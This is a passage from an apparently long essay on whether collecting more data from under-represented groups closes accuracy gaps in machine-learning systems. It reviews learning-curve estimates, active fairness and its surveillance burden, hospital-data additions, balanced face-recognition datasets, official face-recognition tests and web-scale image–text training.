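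As the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people, the false-negative gap fell by 40 per cent. That is a large improvement, but the researchers estimated that unlimited data of the same kind would still leave a gap of about 0.04 in false negatives and 0.08 in false positives. With the full dataset the gaps already stood at 0.06 and 0.078. On these estimates, records of more people would trim the first a little and do nothing for the second. (The women's false-negative rate had a margin of error of 6.4 points, so the first gap was itself uncertain.)

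The income data also show that a model can serve the larger group worse. Men made up two-thirds of the records, yet the model made more mistakes about men overall, and the estimates of noise were higher for them too. Among managers and executives, however, the model missed 41.2 per cent of high-earning women and only 15.7 per cent of high-earning men. Chen and colleagues suspected that the recorded facts explained managers' pay better for men, and suggested finer job categories, which would mean collecting a little more detail about each person.

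The second dataset contained notes on 25,879 intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital, and the model predicted which of them would die there. Hispanic patients had the lowest error of five ethnic groups, although they made up only about 3 per cent of the total and white patients about 71 per cent. Among cancer patients, the error rate ranged from 12 to 30 per cent depending on the group. The researchers estimated that data from more patients would not help here, and recommended adding laboratory results and fuller medical histories.

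Adding examples worked best on the third dataset, 13,244 book reviews from the website Goodreads, where the model predicted the star rating from the text. Only 18 per cent of the reviews were of books by women, and the model's mean squared error was 0.358 for those and 0.224 for books by men. Enlarging the sample in the same proportions reduced both errors but left a gap between them, as did giving the model more features of the text. Adding only reviews of books by women narrowed the gap much more effectively. With equal numbers of both, the error for books by women fell well below that for books by men.

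Chen and colleagues concluded that additional samples are often enough to improve fairness. Their results support this, but only the book-review results suggest that more samples could remove a gap entirely. Book reviews are already public, so using them sacrificed little privacy. Intensive-care patients would have had to supply more intimate data than the reviews.

All of these results assume that the labels are sound. The researchers left historical bias in the labels outside the scope of their work and counted a prediction as wrong when it disagreed with the recorded outcome. That is reasonable when the outcome is death in a hospital, but it would have been misleading for the hospital program, where the label itself was flawed. Anyone who uses the procedure to diagnose missing data therefore needs to check the labels separately. Otherwise, they can only attribute an error gap to the sample,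 the recorded facts or the model, even if the labels caused it.

### The learning curve

To estimate what more people would achieve, Chen and colleagues train the model on samples of increasing size and fit a curve to each group's error:

error = α × n^(−β) + δ

Here n is the number of people from the group in the training data. The first term shrinks as n grows; α sets its size and β sets how fast it shrinks. The constant δ is the error that would remain with unlimited data, which combines the noise with the model's remaining bias.

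As a hypothetical example, suppose α is 1 and β is 0.5 for both groups, so the shrinking term is 1/√n. Suppose also that δ is 0.05 for the larger group and 0.08 for the smaller one.

| People in larger group | People in smaller group | Error, larger group | Error, smaller group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 400 | 0.060 | 0.130 | 0.070 |
| 10,000 | 1,600 | 0.060 | 0.105 | 0.045 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.060 | 0.090 | 0.030 |
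| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.051 | 0.081 | 0.030 |

The first 1,200 additional people narrow the gap by 2.5 points, and the next 8,400 by only 1.5. On average, each early recruit narrows it nearly twelve times as much as each later one. Once the groups are equal in size, collecting equally from both makes the system more accurate for both groups but leaves the gap at 0.03. Even unlimited data from the smaller group alone would only bring the gap down towards 0.02, because that group's error cannot fall below 0.08.

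A real developer does not know δ, and Chen and colleagues warn that it is hard to estimate because the shrinking term dominates at practical sample sizes. This matters for the critics' argument because a developer who cannot tell where the curve flattens can always hope that the next batch of data will help, and the most obvious way to find out is to collect it.

### What a group gains from other people's data

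The curve for each group in the example depends only on that group's numbers. In practice a model that learns from everyone together can apply some of what it learns from one group to another. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, therefore added a term for the size of the whole training set:

error = σ² × n_g^(−p) + τ² × n^(−q) + δ

Now n_g is the number of people from the group, and n is the number from all groups. The constants σ and τ set how much each number matters, and p and q set how fast each term shrinks as its number grows.

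Suppose, in the invented example, that half of the error that shrinks with more data depends on the size of the group and half on the size of the whole dataset. The gap then starts at 0.05 instead of 0.07, because the second half is the same for both groups and cancels out. Raising the smaller group to 1,600 narrows the gap by 1.25 points, half as much as before. The case for collecting more data from the smaller group is therefore weaker when its members already benefit from everyone else's records.

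How much groups benefit from each other's data varies. When Rolf and colleagues trained a model on pictures of animals and vehicles, the fitted curves showed almost no benefit to either group from pictures of the other. On the same census income data that Chen and colleagues used, the fitted value of p for women was only 0.018. With that value, doubling the number of women while keeping the total constant would reduce the group-specific term by about 1 per cent, whereas doubling the whole training set would reduce the shared term by about a third. Rolf and colleagues, citing Chen and colleagues, caution against treating such estimates as instructions because quite different values can fit the same data.

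The researchers ran a simulation that supports this caution. They took a pilot sample of 2,500 reviews of history books and 2,500 of fantasy books, fitted the curves, and used them to choose each genre's share of a new training set. Averaged over ten trials, these shares gave the worse-served genre a lower error than an equal split or the population's proportions did, without reducing overall accuracy. But for a new set of 40,000 reviews, the recommended share of one genre ranged from almost nothing to 82 per cent, depending on which reviews were in the pilot. For a set of 5,000, it never exceeded 4 per cent. A developer who tells a community how many of its members a large project needs may be relying on a similarly unstable forecast.

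More data can even make a classifier worse. Rolf and colleagues trained a skin-cancer classifier on 16,965 images from several medical studies. One study supplied 7,401 of them, all of harmless lesions. When they left that study out, the classifier's score on the other studies rose from 0.890 to 0.905, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Their theory gives developers a reason to over-represent minorities that has nothing to do with fairness. If groups differ only in size, minimising average error across the population requires giving small groups more than their proportional share of the training set, because the first records from a small group improve the model more than additional records from a large one. With p at 0.5, a group that makes up 10 per cent of the population should supply about 19 per cent of the training set. This lends some support to the reply that firms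 would have sought such data anyway. The result also concerns the mix of groups in a training set of fixed size, so a developer can follow the advice by collecting less data from the majority.

### Asking more about some people than others

Separate research covers depth, meaning how much information a system collects about each person. *Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Noriega-Campero, Bakker and colleagues, 2018) proposes that a system should gather more information about people or groups that are hard to classify. The approach is modeled on a good hospital, where doctors stop after a few measurements if the diagnosis is clear and order more tests if it isn't. Active fairness usually applies after training, when the system makes a decision.

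The researchers tested two versions. With group budgets, everyone within a group supplies the same number of facts, but the number differs between the two groups. With individual budgets, the system collects facts about each person until its prediction is certain enough for a decision or no questions remain. In a Mexican survey of 70,305 households, rural poverty was harder to predict than urban poverty, and different group budgets could equalise both false positives and false negatives. On the American income data, no choice of budgets could equalise both for white and non-white people.

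Active fairness can also reduce data collection, because people who are easy to classify answer fewer questions. For the same average number of facts per person, it produced fewer errors in both groups than an older method that equalises error by randomising some of the better-served group's results. But learning whom to ask for less required complete records from everyone in the training set, which in the Mexican case meant 183 features per household.

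*Fair Allocation through Selective Information Acquisition* (Cai, Gaebler and colleagues, 2019) shows why someone might want to answer the extra questions. In its example, a public lender has $2,000 for 13 applicants, and each loan costs it $400. Five applicants have full credit histories, and a loan to any of them is worth $750 to society. The other eight have no formal history. Loans to four of them would be worth $1,000 each and loans to the other four nothing, but the lender can't tell them apart, so the expected value of each loan is $500. It therefore gives all five loans it can afford to the people with histories, for a total value of $3,750. The lender could instead spend $50 per person to check whether the other eight pay their bills. Checking all eight costs $400 and leaves enough for four loans, which go to the four good prospects and produce $4,000.

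The example makes a good case for depth, since four creditworthy people get loans they would otherwise have missed. But the calculation omits the burden on four others, who let the lender look through their bills and got nothing. Cai and colleagues count the lender's screening cost and, for simplicity, assume it is the same for every applicant.

Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019) prove in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?* that an extra fact is useful only if it carries information about the outcome that the existing facts do not. In their exam-score example, the average scores of qualified and unqualified candidates are three standard deviations apart in a disadvantaged group and four in an advantaged group. If half of each group is qualified, the best pass mark misclassifies 6.7 per cent of the disadvantaged candidates and 2.3 per cent of the others. They then add a second,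 independent measure for the disadvantaged group, on which qualified and unqualified candidates differ by one standard deviation, and that group's error rate falls to 5.7 per cent. Matching the advantaged group's 2.3 per cent would take seven such measures, and only disadvantaged candidates would have to supply them.

### Who bears the burden

Cooper and Abrams (2021), a computer scientist and a humanities scholar then at Cornell University, object to this in *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research*. They argue that data collection is often a form of surveillance, and that in the United States it has fallen most heavily on people such as Black activists, Muslims after the attacks of September 2001 and transgender people. Active fairness asks these groups for still more data, while the better-served group provides no more and so becomes relatively more private.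 A researcher who equalises error this way creates a new inequality in the burden of surveillance, which the calculation does not measure.

Cooper and Abrams also criticise how researchers count costs. Noriega-Campero and colleagues assumed that every fact cost the same and left privacy costs to later work. *On Fairness in Budget-Constrained Decision Making* (Bakker, Noriega-Campero and colleagues, 2019) gave different facts different costs but, according to Cooper and Abrams, assumed that revealing a given fact costs everyone the same. That is false of gender identity, since a transgender applicant who discloses it risks discrimination that other applicants do not face. The same assumption persists in the general literature on choosing which facts to acquire. *AFABench* (2025), a test suite for such methods, and *Non-Myopic Active Feature Acquisition via Pathwise Policy Gradients* (2026)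 both give each fact a cost that does not vary from person to person.

The objection applies most strongly to group budgets and the exam example, where the developer singles out a group by name. It applies less to individual budgets, which depend on the system's uncertainty, although members of a group that is harder to predict will still face more questions on average. Cooper and Abrams describe active fairness as gathering more facts and count Chen and colleagues among those who recommend it. But Chen and colleagues got their best result from more examples, which raises the separate issue of where the examples come from.

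Dutta and colleagues anticipate the complaint about undue burden and offer two answers. They first appeal to consent, conceding that the complaint may hold for surveillance of whole populations but arguing that people who seek a job, a loan or treatment come forward willingly and usually prefer a closer look to a quick rejection. This is persuasive for a patient in pain who wants more tests, but weaker for someone who urgently needs a loan and can hardly refuse to show the lender their bills. Their second answer is that institutions can collect the additional facts from everybody. That would equalise the burden, but only by taking more data from people whom the system already classifies well.

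In *Where Is the Normative Proof?*, an earlier version of the argument, Cooper (2020) allowed that extra data collection might be tolerable in health care but thought it almost certainly unfair in mortgage decisions. The lending example makes the judgement about mortgages seem too hasty. Applicants with long credit histories have already shown lenders years of their finances, and for an applicant without one, sharing a record of phone bills may be the only way to compete.

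### Surveillance as a limit

Cooper and Abrams suggest that researchers state openly how much surveillance they consider acceptable and treat that limit as a constraint on the problem. They do not demand an end to all such data collection. The limit might be zero, or it might allow researchers to collect a small set of informative facts instead of collecting data indiscriminately.

If surveillance is a cost, a large enough gain in accuracy can always justify more of it, whereas a constraint sets a limit that holds whatever the gain. Researchers who study the acquisition of facts similarly distinguish soft budgets, which penalise spending, from hard budgets, which cap it for each person. *Non-Myopic Active Feature Acquisition via Pathwise Policy Gradients* notes that, at the same average cost, the best soft budget never produces more error on average than the best hard one, because it can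 spend more on difficult cases. Those cases may well be the people whom Cooper and Abrams want to protect, so protecting them with a cap can mean accepting more error.

In the learning-curve example, the constraint becomes a stopping rule. Suppose the developer and the smaller group agree in advance on the largest error gap they will tolerate and on a limit of 1,600 group members in the training set, 1,200 more than it has now.

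- If they will tolerate a gap of 0.05, the developer stops at about 1,110 people, below the cap.
- If they insist on 0.04, the developer would need 2,500 people. Collection stops at 1,600 with a gap of 0.045, and the developer has to change the model, restrict its use or withdraw it.
- If they insist on 0.01, the developer should not start. Even unlimited records from the smaller group would leave a gap above 0.02.

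The last decision depends on δ, which the developer can only estimate, but the developer can also judge by the results of each batch. With β at 0.5, each fourfold increase in the number of people from a group lowers its error by half as much as the one before. Going from 400 people to 1,600 lowers the smaller group's error by 2.5 points, so adding another 4,800 to reach 6,400 should lower it by a further 1.25 points. The parties can decide before collecting the extra data whether that improvement is worth it, without knowing δ.

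Cooper and Abrams don't say who should set the limit. A developer who sets it alone can raise it whenever a gap remains, so the limit again becomes something to trade off instead of a constraint.

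## Whether data from under-represented groups closes the gap

A learning curve estimates how more records would affect a model's accuracy if they resembled the records the developer already has. But developers often fill a gap with data from elsewhere, such as another hospital or website. A developer with a fixed budget also needs to know whether a record from the under-represented group improves the model for that group more than a record from anyone else would. Researchers have tested the effects of both source and group by changing the training data, retraining the model and measuring each group's accuracy again.

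### Changing a group's share

Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, kept the amount of training data fixed and changed only its make-up. They trained a model on a random part of a dataset, then fine-tuned it, which means training it further on a smaller set. They varied the smaller set's subgroup allocation, the share that comes from a given group. For sex, they made eleven sets of equal size, with the share of images of women rising from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of 10. They did the same for many other attributes, including age, ethnicity, the angle of an X-ray and the year of a comment, and averaged the results over nine runs.

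The models had four tasks: to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, lesions in skin images, and toxic comments on a website, and to sort handwritten digits into odd and even. The researchers had coloured the digits red or green.

For each group, Alloula and colleagues fitted a straight line relating the model's accuracy on that group to the group's share of the training data. On the three real datasets the slopes ran from 0 to 0.14. A slope of 0.14 means that accuracy on a group rises by about 14 percentage points as its share goes from 0 to 100 per cent. The slope was 0 for age in the X-ray data, where the model did equally well on older patients whether or not the fine-tuning set included any. The skin model was almost 10 per cent less accurate on images from one of its source collections if it had not trained on any of them.

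Since the set had a fixed size, every extra X-ray of an older patient replaced one of a younger patient. A slope of 0 therefore means that older patients' X-rays improved the model's accuracy on older patients no more than younger patients' X-rays did. More X-rays of both might still have helped. But with a slope of 0, a developer deciding whom to recruit gains no accuracy by seeking out older patients in particular. The first round of training had also included members of every group. When the researchers retrained whole networks instead of only the last layer, a group's share affected the model's loss, a finer measure of error, up to ten times as strongly.

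Alloula and colleagues then checked three common reasons for expecting a group to gain from a larger share of the training data: it had few examples in the first round, the model started out doing badly on it, or its labels were lopsided, with far more cases of one answer than the other. None of these consistently predicted which groups gained. Patients with support devices made up less than 20 per cent of the first X-ray training set, but a larger share in the second did not improve the model's results for them. Some of the groups with the worst initial results hardly improved either. This is a problem for gap-filling because a low count and a high error rate are the two facts that usually persuade a developer to collect more data, and the two that journalists and vendors relied on after *Gender Shades*.

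### Why some groups gain and others don't

Alloula and colleagues explain their results by how the model represents patients. A neural network converts each input into a list of numbers, which works like a position on a map. Its last layer then draws a boundary on the map between "fluid" and "no fluid". If the model puts sick older patients in the same place as sick younger ones, a boundary learned from the young will also work for the old. If it puts them in different places, a boundary learned from one group may be badly wrong for the other, and the model needs examples of both. The researchers call this the latent separation hypothesis: the further apart the model places two groups, the more its accuracy on each group depends on that group's share of the training data.

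With the coloured digits, a model that separates odd from even can ignore colour, so it should place a red 4 close to a green 4. But it has to recognise the digit, so it will place a 4 some way from an 8 even though both are even. The hypothesis therefore predicts that the share of red digits won't matter but the share of low digits will, and both predictions were correct. The colour groups and the low and high digits had the same starting accuracy, initial share and balance of labels, so no one could have predicted the difference from the three common reasons.

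The researchers measure separation between groups with the same true label, such as sick women and sick men. The distance between two groups is the largest difference between their shares in any region of the map. If a region contains 60 per cent of the sick women and 50 per cent of the sick men, the distance is at least 0.10. The distance ranges from 0, when the groups coincide, to 1, when they don't overlap.

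They also prove a theorem. Suppose the distance is no more than ε for either label, and someone trains the last layer twice, on two sets that differ only in the groups' shares. Then, for each group,

change in the group's accuracy ≤ 2ε + change in overall accuracy

where both changes count as positive numbers. If ε is 0.01 and overall accuracy changes by half a point, no group's accuracy can change by more than 2.5 points, whatever the shares.

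The theorem is only an upper limit. It guarantees that a group which the model barely distinguishes from the others has little to gain from a larger share. It does not prove that a well-separated group will gain, and it holds only while the model's map stays fixed. The limit also loosens quickly. Between low and high digits the distance was 0.17, so the theorem would allow a change of 34 points or more. Between red and green digits the distance was about half that, which would still allow 17 points, although the real change was close to nothing. (Estimates of the distance tend to run high in small samples, so the true limits may be tighter.)

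The rest of the hypothesis depends on experiments. In the real datasets, groups that were further apart were more sensitive to their share of the data. This correlation held when the researchers retrained whole networks, though it ranged from 0.33 to 0.93. When they trained a model to keep groups closer together, the distance fell by about 13 per cent and the slope fell from 0.01 to 0.00. The slope changed in the predicted direction, but it was already close to zero, and Alloula and colleagues call the evidence of a causal link preliminary.

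In the medical datasets, the widest separations generally came from how the image was taken rather than who was in it. The researchers confirmed this on two large radiology models, each trained on more than a million images. Balancing the fine-tuning data by gender or race had little effect, whereas balancing it by procedure or X-ray angle raised the groups' average accuracy by about 3 points. A hospital worried about accuracy for its female patients might therefore first check whether it takes their X-rays differently.

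Alloula and colleagues acknowledge that a company could use their findings as an excuse not to spend money on data about marginalised people. They also warn that the groups they studied are coarse. A model that is unaffected by the balance between white and non-white patients may still be affected by the balance between the ethnic groups that the label "non-white" lumps together.

### Records from other hospitals

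Developers rarely have unused records from the right place, so a hospital that runs short of its own data usually uses records from other hospitals. This introduces distribution shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is used on. The other hospitals may treat sicker patients, order different tests or record them differently.

Shen, Raji and Chen (2024), in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, studied this using records from twelve American hospitals and models that predicted which intensive-care patients would die. To choose whose data to add to a given hospital's, they trained a second model to tell its records from another hospital's, and judged the two hospitals more similar the harder their records were to tell apart. They then added data from the three most similar hospitals and measured the gap in accuracy between the best-served and worst-served groups.

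At hospital 443, the gap shrank from 33 points to 5, and accuracy for the worst-served group rose from 58 to 83 per cent. At hospital 199, the same method widened the gap from 20 points to 45, and accuracy for the worst-served group fell from 75 to 50 per cent. The model's overall score for ranking hospital 199's patients still rose slightly, from 0.842 to 0.855 out of 1, so someone who looked only at that score would have considered the new data a success.

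Shen and colleagues think small samples probably explain the bad result at hospital 199, and the hospital's records support this. Only 42 of its 2,529 patients were Black and 3 were Asian, so a test set of 400 patients would contain about seven Black patients and perhaps no Asian ones. In a group of four, one more mistake would lower accuracy from 75 to 50 per cent.

Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, used the same hospitals to test whether any simple rule could identify data that would help a particular group. For each hospital, they trained a model on 1,000 of its patients and tested it on 400 others. They then added 1,000 patients from a second hospital, or only its patients from one ethnic group, and trained again. As a control, they added 1,000 more patients from the first hospital.

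The researchers tried the two rules that gap-filling suggests, choosing the hospital whose data would most increase a group's share of the training set and choosing the hospital with the most records from that group. Neither rule reliably predicted an improvement for the group. Nor did the earlier study's measure of closeness when they applied it to one ethnic group at a time.

Adding the same data could also help one group and harm another. At hospital 458, adding data from any of the hospitals improved accuracy for Black and white patients but almost always reduced it for patients recorded as "Other". More data from a hospital's own patients generally helped, though data from at least one other hospital usually helped more.

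The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, after the best, median and worst additions for each group. The columns marked "calibrated" include a correction to the model's predictions, which Tan and colleagues tested as an alternative to better data.

| Added source | Black | Black, calibrated | Other | Other, calibrated | White | White, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
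| Best | +4.2 | +3.4 | +6.1 | +8.7 | +2.3 | +2.8 |
| Median | +0.6 | +1.5 | +1.2 | +0.1 | +0.7 | +2.2 |
| Worst | −4.1 | −5.9 | −3.4 | −13.0 | −3.4 | +1.2 |

For Black patients, a typical addition of data had almost no effect, with a gain much smaller than its 2.6-point margin of error. Good additions helped about as much as bad ones hurt, so a hospital that accepted any data it could get would risk worsening its Black patients' results.

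These figures probably exaggerate how much the choice of source matters. Tan and colleagues identified the best source after seeing the results. With about a dozen candidates and few patients in some groups, one source is likely to look good by luck and another to look bad. At hospital 420, where 5 per cent of patients were Black, a test set would contain about 20 Black patients, and each wrong prediction would lower the measured accuracy for that group by 5 percentage points. Small numbers also make real patterns hard to detect, so a group's share of the data may matter somewhat even though the study found no significant effect.

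The researchers repeated the work with records from a Boston hospital, treating its emergency, elective and urgent admissions as separate sources. Adding emergency patients to the urgent data raised accuracy by 1.6 points for white patients and reduced it by 4.2 points for Black patients. But the urgent data included only 17 Black patients.

### Mean discrepancy and calibration

One measure did track the changes in accuracy. Mean discrepancy is the difference between how often a model predicts an outcome in a group and how often the outcome occurs. Suppose that 10 of a hospital's 100 Black patients die, and the model predicts 25 deaths. The discrepancy is 0.15. At least 15 of the predictions must be wrong, so accuracy cannot be higher than 85 per cent. In general,

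accuracy ≤ 1 − mean discrepancy

A small discrepancy doesn't guarantee good predictions. If ten patients died but the model predicted the deaths of ten others who survived, the discrepancy would be 0 and 20 predictions would be wrong.

Mortality was only 1.9 per cent at one of the twelve hospitals, compared with 5 to 10 per cent at others. Data from a hospital where few Black patients die can make a model underestimate deaths among Black patients elsewhere, however many records it adds. Tan and colleagues found that when an added source reduced a minority group's mean discrepancy, accuracy for that group tended to rise. This is partly arithmetic, since the discrepancy measures one component of the error, but it still explains how adding many records from a group can make a model less accurate for that group.

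The researchers recommend adding the source that most reduces the group's discrepancy. To apply this rule, a developer must already have the candidate source's data, train a model on them and compare its predictions with the group's outcomes at the home hospital. The developer can therefore use the rule to decide which data to keep, but not whether to ask for them. Comparing published death rates would avoid the need to have the data first, because hospitals could share the rates without releasing anybody's records. But when Shen and colleagues compared the hospitals' death rates by age, race and sex, the differences did not predict how well a model trained at one hospital would work at another.

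Calibration adjusts a model's predictions after training. If the model assigns a 20 per cent risk of death to a set of patients and only 10 per cent of them die, calibration lowers the figure. Tan and colleagues compared the best data source without calibration to worse sources with it, and the best source nearly always gave better results. Comparing the best source with worse ones favours data selection, but the results do show that calibration usually could not make up for a poor choice of source.

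Combining a good source with calibration worked best for white patients and for those recorded as "Other". For Black patients, the best source did better on its own. Tan and colleagues write that the combination improved the worst cases, but their figures show this only for white patients. For the other two groups, calibration made the worst cases worse, by almost 10 points for "Other".

In this study, the best available data source improved accuracy for all three groups, and Tan and colleagues conclude that choosing the right data matters more than correcting the model afterwards. Their evidence counts only against indiscriminate collection, including taking every available record of an under-represented group.

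### Training on balanced sets of faces

The idea of missing data took hold in face recognition, where researchers have had years to test it. In *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets*, Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues (2021) used a public collection that sorts faces into four categories, African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian, with 7,000 people in each. They built 89 training sets with different racial mixes, each containing 5,000 people and 18 pictures per person. The trained models then judged whether two pictures showed the same person. The researchers measured bias as the variance in accuracy across the four groups, which is 0 when all four are equal.

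Training on equal shares of each category did not produce the least bias. A set with 30 per cent African faces and 23.3 per cent of each other category produced a lower variance with the same overall accuracy of 75 per cent. Even training on African faces alone caused less bias than training on equal shares. The lowest variance came from a set that was one-quarter African and three-quarters Asian, with no Caucasian or Indian faces.

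These results give some support to targeted collection, since African faces were especially useful, but they are evidence against the common belief that a fair dataset needs equal numbers from each group. The ranking of the 89 sets is somewhat uncertain because a few will have ranked high by chance. Low variance also doesn't mean a model is good, since a model that is equally bad for everyone has a variance of 0.

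Gwilliam and colleagues also found that adding more pictures of people already in a training set could improve accuracy across the racial categories more than adding pictures of new people. A developer who did this would photograph fewer new people but would hold more pictures of each person.

 The models in *Mitigating Face Recognition Bias via Group Adaptive Classifier* (2020) learned from the same balanced collection, and they were still most accurate for white faces. The researchers then removed white people from the training set in steps until none were left. They concluded that white faces had been improving recognition for the other groups as well as for white people. (Removing them also made the training set smaller, which may account for some of the loss.)

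Balanced training data is not strictly necessary either. *Characterizing the Variability in Face Recognition Accuracy Relative to Race* (2019) covers four face-matching programs. One of them, trained on a collection that nobody had tried to balance, separated pictures of the same person from pictures of different people at least as well for African-Americans as for white Americans.

Researchers have also tried balancing training data by sex. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023) describes how Albiero and colleagues trained two networks from scratch on equal numbers of men and women, with equal numbers of pictures. Gwilliam and colleagues note that differences in accuracy between men and women have persisted after such balancing.

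### What equal numbers leave out

A demographic label captures little of what makes a face hard to recognise. *Can the accuracy bias by facial hairstyle be reduced* (2024) found that beards and moustaches affected accuracy for both African-American and white men, even when the training set was perfectly balanced by facial hairstyle. Larger training sets improved recognition overall but widened the accuracy gap between hairstyles. Because facial hair affected the two racial groups differently, an auditor could mistake some of its effect for racial bias.

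Test sets have a similar weakness. In *What Should Be Balanced in a "Balanced" Face Recognition Dataset?*, Wu and Bowyer (2023) found that even when each group had the same number of people and pictures, the pictures could differ between groups in head pose, brightness and image quality, all of which affect accuracy. Some of the accuracy gap that a developer hopes to close with new training data may therefore come from differences between the test pictures.

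Some pictures from the same group are more useful for training than others. *Balancing Beyond Discrete Categories* (2025) proposes balancing datasets using continuous scores instead of fixed categories, and three versions of this approach reduced two measures of bias.

Another difficulty is that operators usually set face recognition so strictly that two strangers almost never match, so false matches come only from the most similar-looking pairs. Linghu, Mohammad and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning*, point out that balancing can improve the average similarity score without fixing these extreme cases.

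Suppose, for example, that pairs of strangers in two groups have the same average similarity, 0.2, and that their scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.10 in the first group and 0.12 in the second. If the program reports a match above 0.6, about 3 in 100,000 pairs from the first group will match falsely, compared with about 43 in 100,000 from the second, roughly 14 times as many despite the same average. Linghu and colleagues addressed this problem directly in training by choosing which pairs of faces the model compared, and got fairer results than balancing alone had given.

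Balancing the data has worked better on the simpler task of guessing a person's gender. Bahiru and colleagues narrowed the gap between Black and white women with a balanced dataset, though they also report a modest fall in overall accuracy. They consider such data more effective than many complicated changes to the model.

### Official tests

Government tests show whether the gaps in commercial face recognition have closed, but little about why. The most detailed recent figures come from *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), by Britain's National Physical Laboratory. The laboratory tested the version of a Cognitec program that police use to search the Police National Database. It photographed 401 volunteers and searched for them among about 180,000 police custody pictures, with equal numbers from each ethnic group and sex.

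The table gives the results in per cent at two thresholds, the levels of similarity above which the program reports a match.

| Group | False matches when the person was absent (threshold 0.8) | Correct matches when the person was present (threshold 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.04 | 91 |
| Asian | 4.0 | 98 |
| Black | 5.5 | 87 |

Among Black people, the program returned a false match in 9.9 per cent of searches for women and 0.4 per cent for men. The stricter threshold removed this gap without any new training data by eliminating all false matches, but it exposed another gap, because the program then missed more Black people than white or Asian people.

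The program was best at finding Asian people who were present, but it was also much more likely to report a false match for them than for white people. A program that gives higher similarity scores to Asian faces in general would produce both results. The results don't fit the simple explanation that the program had too little information about Asian faces.

NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a page of the US standards institute's own test results, distinguishes the causes of false matches from those of missed matches. False matches can occur even with excellent pictures, when an algorithm's scores for one group are shifted relative to another's, and NIST names under-representation in the training data as one possible reason. Missed matches depend heavily on photography. They can occur when a dark face gets too little light or a camera isn't adjusted for a very tall or short person. More varied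 training pictures could plausibly reduce false matches, but better lighting may do more to reduce missed matches.

Singal's *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (September 2026) reports that differences between groups persisted in NIST's latest results for programs that compare one face with another. In November, police inspectors in Britain found that the facial recognition algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which relays a story in The Guardian.

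Some products do much better, however. The tested Cognitec version was out of date, and Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports the company's claim that later upgrades had significantly reduced bias. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Cognitec test reports that the government had bought a replacement. The replacement is an Idemia algorithm, and the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of its test reports settings that combine high accuracy with no significant variation between demographic groups. Neither company's improvement is evidence for or against gap-filling, because the published results do not disclose what changed in the training data.

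### When added data help

Adding targeted data has clearly worked in some cases, such as the extra reviews of books by women and the borrowed records at hospital 443. Together with the failures, these cases suggest several conditions for closing the gap.

Adding data from a group helps that group most when the model cannot learn enough from other groups' data. A developer can check this before collecting data by measuring how far apart the current model places the groups. The check requires labelled examples from each group and becomes unreliable when there are few, as in the skin dataset, where the smallest group had 60 images. If the groups lie close together, Alloula and colleagues recommend spending the money on more and better data in general.

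The new records must also resemble the cases the system will handle. For a hospital, this means similar patients, similar record-keeping and similar rates of the outcome within the group. For a face-recognition system, it includes similar lighting, poses and camera quality. A thousand studio portraits of Black women may do little to improve a program that searches blurred street footage, even though they would make the dataset look more demographically balanced.

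Even then, more records cannot correct prejudiced labels or settle cases in which the recorded facts fit either outcome. *Data-IQ* (Seedat, Bica and colleagues, 2022) offers a way to find such ambiguous cases in tables of records. For each person, the method averages p × (1 − p) over the course of training, where p is the probability the model gives to the right answer. The average is highest, at 0.25, when p stays at 0.5 throughout. A developer could use the method to see whether a badly served group contains many ambiguous cases, though Seedat and colleagues did not design it around demographic groups.

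Finally, the developer needs enough members of the group in the test set to tell whether the added data helped. If a model is right about 80 per cent of a group, the margin of error is about 18 points either way in a test on 20 people, and less than 2 in a test on 2,000. In the hospital study, the best addition for Black patients produced a gain of 4.2 points. A single test on 20 patients could easily miss a gain or a loss of that size.

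## Diversity as a reason for larger web datasets

Developers who use hospital records can choose which hospitals the records come from, but developers of general image models mostly take whatever is on the web. One argument for collecting more web data is that it will also include people, places and languages that are rare online. By this reasoning, inclusion is a reason to collect data about everyone.

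The clearest example comes from Google DeepMind. For *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025), Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues trained models on 100 billion pairs of pictures and text from the web, ten times as many as in the largest dataset previously reported. The extra data hardly improved scores on standard tests, but it raised scores on tests of cultural diversity. The researchers concluded that "this data scale is vital for building truly inclusive multimodal systems", which handle both pictures and text.

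Inclusion thus became the main argument for more data once more data had stopped improving scores, which had been the usual argument. This fits the critics' view that fairness is a respectable reason to keep collecting. But Wang and colleagues built the dataset to find out what more data would do, and the benefits for inclusion were one of their findings, so the study is weak evidence that concern for inclusion caused the collection.

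### How the experiment worked

Each pair consists of an image and the words that a web page attaches to it, such as a caption or the page's title. The model learns to represent images and texts as points in a shared space, with each image close to its own text and far from other texts. It can then label a new image by choosing the closest of several phrases.

A model trained on more pairs usually also trains for longer, so it is hard to tell whether the variety or the extra training helped. Wang and colleagues therefore trained every model on 100 billion examples, counting repeats. One model trained on a billion pairs a hundred times, another on 10 billion pairs ten times, and a third on all 100 billion once. The smaller datasets were random samples of the largest. The researchers removed harmful images and personal information but did not filter the pairs by quality or language, and they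 repeated the experiment with models of three sizes.

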